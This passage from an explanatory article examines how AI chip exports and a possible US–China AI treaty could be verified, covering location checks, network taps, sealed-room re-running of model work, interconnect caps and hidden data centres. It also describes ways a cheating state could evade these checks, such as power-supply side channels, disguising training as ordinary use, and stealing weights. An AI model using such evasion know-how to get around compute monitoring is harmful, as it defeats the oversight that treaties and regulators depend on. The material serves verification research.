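China had objected in July, when lawmakers were moving to add the three measures to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's more specific worry dates from the H20 dispute, when its regulator cited American plans for location tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips.

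That worry is partly justified. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and its rough distance from the server, but this gives nobody control over it. The owner can watch the messages and block them. But a later law could require chips to stop working when they don't check in, and a firmware update might be enough to add this feature. Buyers in countries that have no dispute with the United States may also dislike having to report to an American server every month. Publishing the code that answers the challenge, and letting outsiders review it, would help show that it does nothing else.

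### Remote users and stolen weights

A good end-use check can establish that a particular chip exists and where it is. The officer is also supposed to confirm that the buyer uses it as intended, which is much harder with AI chips than with most goods. An officer inspecting a machine tool can usually see its products next to it, but a rack of accelerators looks and sounds the same whether it is recommending films or simulating a missile, and the records of what it has computed belong to the buyer.

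A chip's user may also be in another country. A Chinese company could rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and all of them would pass a visit, a signed challenge and a delay measurement. The defence bill deals with this separately by telling the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. To enforce that, officials would have to check the cloud company's customers, because serial numbers don't show who is renting the chips. Those customers may sign up through a front company, as the buyers in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

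A favourable rating gives little reassurance to an AI developer whose weights run on rented servers abroad. The export control officer doesn't ask who has an administrator's account or where the backups are, and a thief can copy the weights without moving any accelerators. The delay measurement could be of some use if the developer ran it before sending the key that decrypts the weights. If someone had moved the server to another country, its response would arrive too late and the developer would not send the key.

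## Inspecting a rival's data centre under a treaty

An export control officer mainly wants to know where a chip is. If the United States and China agreed to limit what they do with AI, their inspectors would also have to find out what the other side's chips are computing, inside buildings that hold some of its most valuable secrets. No such treaty exists, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a treaty would need. One such method is a remote video tour in which the auditor tells the person with the camera where to go.

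### Why rivals might let each other in

A state that limits its own AI development could fall behind a rival that secretly carries on, so neither is likely to sign a treaty without a way to check that the other is complying. The most basic check is to count the chips, because a limit on AI computing achieves little if half the computers are undeclared. Inspectors would also return to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment they installed.

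Inspectors may even want to confirm that nobody can steal the other side's weights, because a treaty can limit the use of a model only if every copy is in a known place. A thief could run a stolen copy in a country that never signed the treaty.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how feasible dozens of checks would be. They assumed the cheater is a state in RAND's top class, OC5, with physical access to its own chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evading the rules.

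| Check | Feasibility | Time to develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a register of who owns which chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Visit data centres and count the chips by their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly watch the perimeter and everything that passes through the gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Cap the data flow between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
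| Fit chips with tamper-evident seals or packaging | High | 1–5 years |
| Re-run part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Build a data centre that both sides trust, for the re-running | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Put a secure monitoring processor next to each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Block the operations that training needs | Low | 2–15 years |

These are rough estimates from November 2024. The checks that mostly need people and access could start soon, while those that need new hardware could take years. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, so a government that lets inspectors walk around needs less specialised hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

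Scher and Thiergart add that it may be easy to confirm that a data centre can prevent the theft of chips, but harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights need. Simple bookkeeping shows part of the reason. For chips, inspectors can calculate

missing chips = chips at the last visit + deliveries − removals − chips today

and ask questions if the answer isn't zero. The same sum for weights gives zero even after a theft, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original. Inspectors would have to examine every account, cable and drive that could carry the weights out.

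The inspectors also work for one of the governments most likely to steal the model weights. Chinese operators who showed American inspectors their data centre's weakest points would be helping the attacker they fear most, and American operators would face the same problem with Chinese inspectors. Negotiators might have to settle for a narrower inspection, such as a test of the limit on outbound data, which inspectors can do without learning anyone's password.

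### A visit, a recording and a re-run

The most detailed recent plan for such an inspection is probably Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Cankaya wants a system that fits existing chips, needs no new technology, and works even if either side's government conspires with its companies to cheat. In the draft, Cankaya repeatedly asks experts to point out mistakes.

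Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre that runs an approved model for customers, while Chinese inspectors visit an American one under the same rules. The accelerators are grouped into pods of a few hundred. Each pod may communicate with the outside only over links fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing data. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps.

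The inspectors start by following each cable that leaves a pod to confirm that it goes through a tap. They then compare the seals on the equipment with their records. They also pick a few optical splitters at random, put in spares and take the originals to a laboratory. A splitter sends the light from one fibre into two. The simplest kind is just glass fused to glass, so a microscope can show whether anyone has added something.

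Inspectors can also check whether a server holds an undeclared model. They fill its memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back within a tight deadline. If a model were still in memory, the random data wouldn't all fit, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take too long. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives.

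Between visits, guards and sensors track who enters, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. The taps record the traffic. For example, when a customer asks the model to summarise a contract, the tap computes hashes of the request and the answer as they pass. Only the hashes, which don't reveal the contract, leave the building. The Chinese operator has to keep the original data and can't later substitute a more innocent request, because its hash would be different.

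Months later, the American side picks some hashes at random, including the ones for this request. The operator takes the matching data to a sealed room in the same data centre. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, including one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model on the same request and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then checks whether the treaty allowed this model and this use. If the systems all agree, a very short verdict leaves the room.

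The re-run has to match exactly, and computers round their results, so even the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software version, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. According to Cankaya, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model is serving customers.

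Inspectors only need to re-run a random sample of the work. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen pieces gives a 95% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one piece in a thousand, by the same calculation used earlier for altered chips. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

### What each side has to trust

The American side relies on its own taps and computers in the sealed room. The Chinese operator worries that those devices will send out more than they should. A splitter therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator computes the same hashes and compares them with what the tap sent.

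The timing or colour of the light could still carry a hidden message. The operator's equipment therefore receives each signal, converts it to electricity and sends it on as new light with its own timing. Another splitter lets the American side confirm that the content hasn't changed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the recording device in more detail. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which they can take apart, and the physical security that keeps everything in place, but neither has to trust the other's chips.

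The re-running requires fast AI accelerators, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the accelerator the request but not the recorded answer. Even a compromised accelerator then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the recorded answer.

The plan avoids deep inspection of silicon because inspectors would probably fail to detect tampering. Imaging one large accelerator with a microscope could take years, and some altered cells look identical to the originals. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

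However, all this depends on the taps, which must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). A cheating operator could, for instance, bypass them by making a server's power supply flicker in a pattern that someone outside can read. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to push such hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to zero.

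At one kilobit per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text per second, or 2.7 million a day. A bandwidth limit that makes stealing the weights impractical could still let a small forbidden project send out its results.

### When an alarm goes off

Cankaya doesn't try to make cheating impossible. A state that wants to cheat secretly should be put off if

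chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

so the checks only have to catch it once. But this works only if both sides can tell cheating from a fault. A mismatch might come from a secret training run, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If inspectors shrug off mismatches, a cheater has a ready excuse, and if they treat every bug as a violation, the treaty won't last long.

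Under the plan, an operator who can't produce data that match a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, since the cause may be technical. If the computers in the sealed room produce different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation also begins. Cankaya wants both sides to find out beforehand which false alarms are typical, and to agree on steps that reveal more and more information until the cause is clear. The draft doesn't specify those steps.

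False alarms are probably the plan's weakest part. If inspectors check 3,000 pieces of work a day and 0.1% of honest ones set off an alarm, there would be about 1,100 false alarms a year. An operator who cheats on one piece of work in 10,000 would add about 110 real alarms, which inspectors could easily miss among the false ones. Repeating the re-run would remove false alarms caused by errors in the sealed room, but not those caused by errors in the original computation, which look just like false declarations.

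Readers raised this problem in the comments on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the draft's version on the forum LessWrong. They were especially worried about AI "inspector agents", which would judge whether a use is forbidden and sometimes be wrong. One reader wrote that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the inspectors learned to ignore them. That seems right for vague rules, such as a ban on helping with deception campaigns. It is less of a problem for a list of approved models, because a model is either on the list or not.

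The same reader doubted that exact re-running would work for whole fleets, because one unpredictable component or software update can break it. Cankaya replied that software for running models (inference) usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader conceded this. Training is harder, and Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing newly trained models afterwards.

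### Checks in the chip, the casing or the whole building

The checks could instead sit next to the accelerator. In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a small processor that monitors the accelerator's activity and checks it against agreed rules. A secure casing protects both. If the treaty only needs to verify past work, the casing only has to show evidence of tampering. To guarantee future behaviour, it also has to disable the accelerator permanently when someone breaks in. Otherwise, a state could leave the treaty, remove the processor and keep using the same chips.

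This design captures much more than a tap at the edge of a pod would, and inspectors would mainly have to check casings. But both sides have to trust the same processor. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be open so that anyone can look for backdoors. That helps, but an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

It would also take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to get the processor into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips stop mattering for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Scher and Thiergart think a version for existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

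Aarne (2025), in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, applies the idea to a whole building. Attestation from the machines would be combined with tamper-evident cameras and door controls whose records outsiders can verify. If a door record shows that two technicians opened a rack at 14:10 on Tuesday, an outsider could check the footage and see whether the rack's machines still report the same identities. This would be very useful to a regulator or a customer, but weaker between rival states, because cameras and door locks also contain chips, and a rival may not trust whoever made them. Each side might therefore have to install its own camera in the same corridor.

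States can use more than one design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, though a whistleblower programme helps little if the few people who know about a violation are loyal. Cheating would be much harder for a state that had to both fool the taps and keep every engineer quiet.

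### What nuclear inspectors already do

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors regularly verify these accounts through on-site measurements, checks of the facility's layout, and surveillance.

Inspectors don't have to stay on site if they leave seals and cameras behind. If the seal on a container of uranium is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again, and a camera can show whether anyone moved the container while they were away. The same would work for accelerators that a treaty requires a state to keep switched off. Scher and Thiergart mention the crude but convincing option of stacking the chips on a table instead of in server racks, so that a camera could confirm they are idle.

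Nuclear and chemical inspections use managed access. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route, but has to offer them some other way to answer their question. In a data centre, the host could hide the labels on a rack but let the inspectors follow its cables.

The closest precedent for the sealed room is the information barrier, designed for inspecting nuclear warheads. A warhead's radiation can show that it is genuine, but also reveals secrets about its design. CIVET, a system that Cankaya describes, analyses the radiation with software that both sides developed, on simple hardware that both can inspect, and gives the inspectors only a yes or no. TRIS does something similar with custom electronics. Cankaya's room would likewise analyse customers' requests and model weights without revealing them to the inspectors, but its computers would have to run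 a large AI model, which is far more complicated than comparing radiation measurements.

Rivals have also accepted each other's inspectors for long periods. *If you can't trust, then verify* recalls that Americans were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians checked a site in Utah. This worked well because missiles are too big to carry out unnoticed. Similar checks would suit accelerators fairly well, since whole servers are bulky, but they wouldn't stop someone from carrying out model weights on a small drive.

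Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms from two-party agreements. In agreements with more members, an international body or other outsider carried out the inspections in nearly half of the cases.

### Why computation is harder to inspect than uranium

Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell them apart without knowing anyone's intentions. Permitted and forbidden computation have no comparable physical difference, and nothing in the chip shows afterwards which kind it ran.

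Inspectors could look for indirect signs, such as how much power the chips draw, but a state can fake these. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it, for example, 20% slower, which a government could easily tolerate.

Data traffic is a better sign of training because training large models requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two connected servers with two Nvidia A100 accelerators each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Ordinary use of models stayed below one megabyte per second, even for images and video, apart from a spike when a model loaded. A cap of one megabyte per second would therefore allow ordinary use but make normal training far too slow.

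They then tried to get round the cap with DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges data much less often. It cut the traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send under the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap withstands this basic attempt, but they used small models and only four accelerators. Their monitoring software also ran on the inspected party's servers, so a dishonest operator could have tampered with it. Better training methods may make the cap even less effective, and the cap can't distinguish an approved use of a model from a forbidden one.

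Re-running avoids the need for a physical trace, but it doesn't show what the chips did during unaccounted time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of a year's work. The other 5% is 4.4 million chip-hours. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in that time. One treaty proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so the unexplained 5% could hide several violations. Other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which this data centre could not reach on its own in a year. Inspectors therefore need much more complete records to enforce a lower limit.

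### Spies and hidden sites

Governments will object that foreign inspectors are spies. An article in Lawfare answers that cryptography can prove the result of a computation without revealing the data, so inspectors don't have to see any secrets. In Cankaya's plan, such proofs might eventually replace the sealed room, and the weights and requests would then never reach the rival's computers. But the proofs are still slow to produce. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single run of a fairly small model on 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one accelerator. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take the accelerator 28 days.

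Until then, the sealed room is itself a risk, because a rival controls the computers that handle weights inside it. Cankaya writes that even a few leaked bits could matter. A device could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. The inspectors would also remember the doors, the guards' routines and the people they met. Cryptography can't prevent that, but the host can limit it with managed access, escorts and inspectors who watch each other.

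Secret data centres are a bigger problem because no inspector will visit them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before outsiders miss it. Satellites reliably find data centres above ten megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, mostly because their cooling equipment is large. The ten-megawatt threshold comes from one analysis, in which software found every site in the sample above that size and missed every smaller one. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

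Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out that a state has hidden a data centre with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips may have no traceable owner. Cankaya accepts that a state could defeat the whole system by building data centres the other side doesn't know about, but leaves the problem to others. Strict monitoring could make the problem worse, because a state has more reason to hide its chips if the monitored ones are slow and inconvenient to use.

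The best reply is to track the chips instead of searching for buildings. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need. A treaty could require every new accelerator to be tracked from the factory to a monitored data centre, so outsiders would have to search only for older chips. These become less useful every year, but if a treaty were signed soon, millions of them would already be in use.

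### Time to build and unequal access

Another objection is that these measures will come too late. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research first. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is somewhat more optimistic, finding that it appears possible to verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, but this assumes that somebody has already developed it and tested it by attacking it. States could start counting chips and guarding gates much earlier, and add taps later.

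The inspectors may also be hard to hire. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the inspection rules of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work, whereas AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that rules for inspecting it would need constant revision. But not everyone on the team has to be an AI engineer, since an electrician can trace the cables while the AI experts stay at home and decide which work to re-run.

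Access could also be unequal. A state with more data centres has more to reveal, and a state with none may have to trust inspections it takes no part in. Nuclear treaties are a discouraging example, since five states may keep their weapons while most others have promised never to acquire any. Two rivals can make access more equal by using the same taps and making the same number of random checks, because the number needed doesn't depend on how many chips the other side has. An international body could take part on behalf of other states, for example by supplying the third computer in the sealed room. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

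### What exists so far

Nobody seems to have inspected a rival state's AI data centre, even as an exercise. The tested pieces come from different places and have never worked together:

- Companies sell network taps and optical splitters, and according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps for checking AI.
- Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a small open model, Qwen3 4B, in software, though not yet efficiently.
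- Amodo has run early experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data.
- Arms control researchers have built information barriers for warheads.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed their recording device on paper and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that workshop participants were planning small demonstrations that connect taps to a secure set of computers that would do the re-running. The sealed room with three computer systems, each secured against the other two, and a cheap way to block hidden signals across a whole data centre are both still designs.
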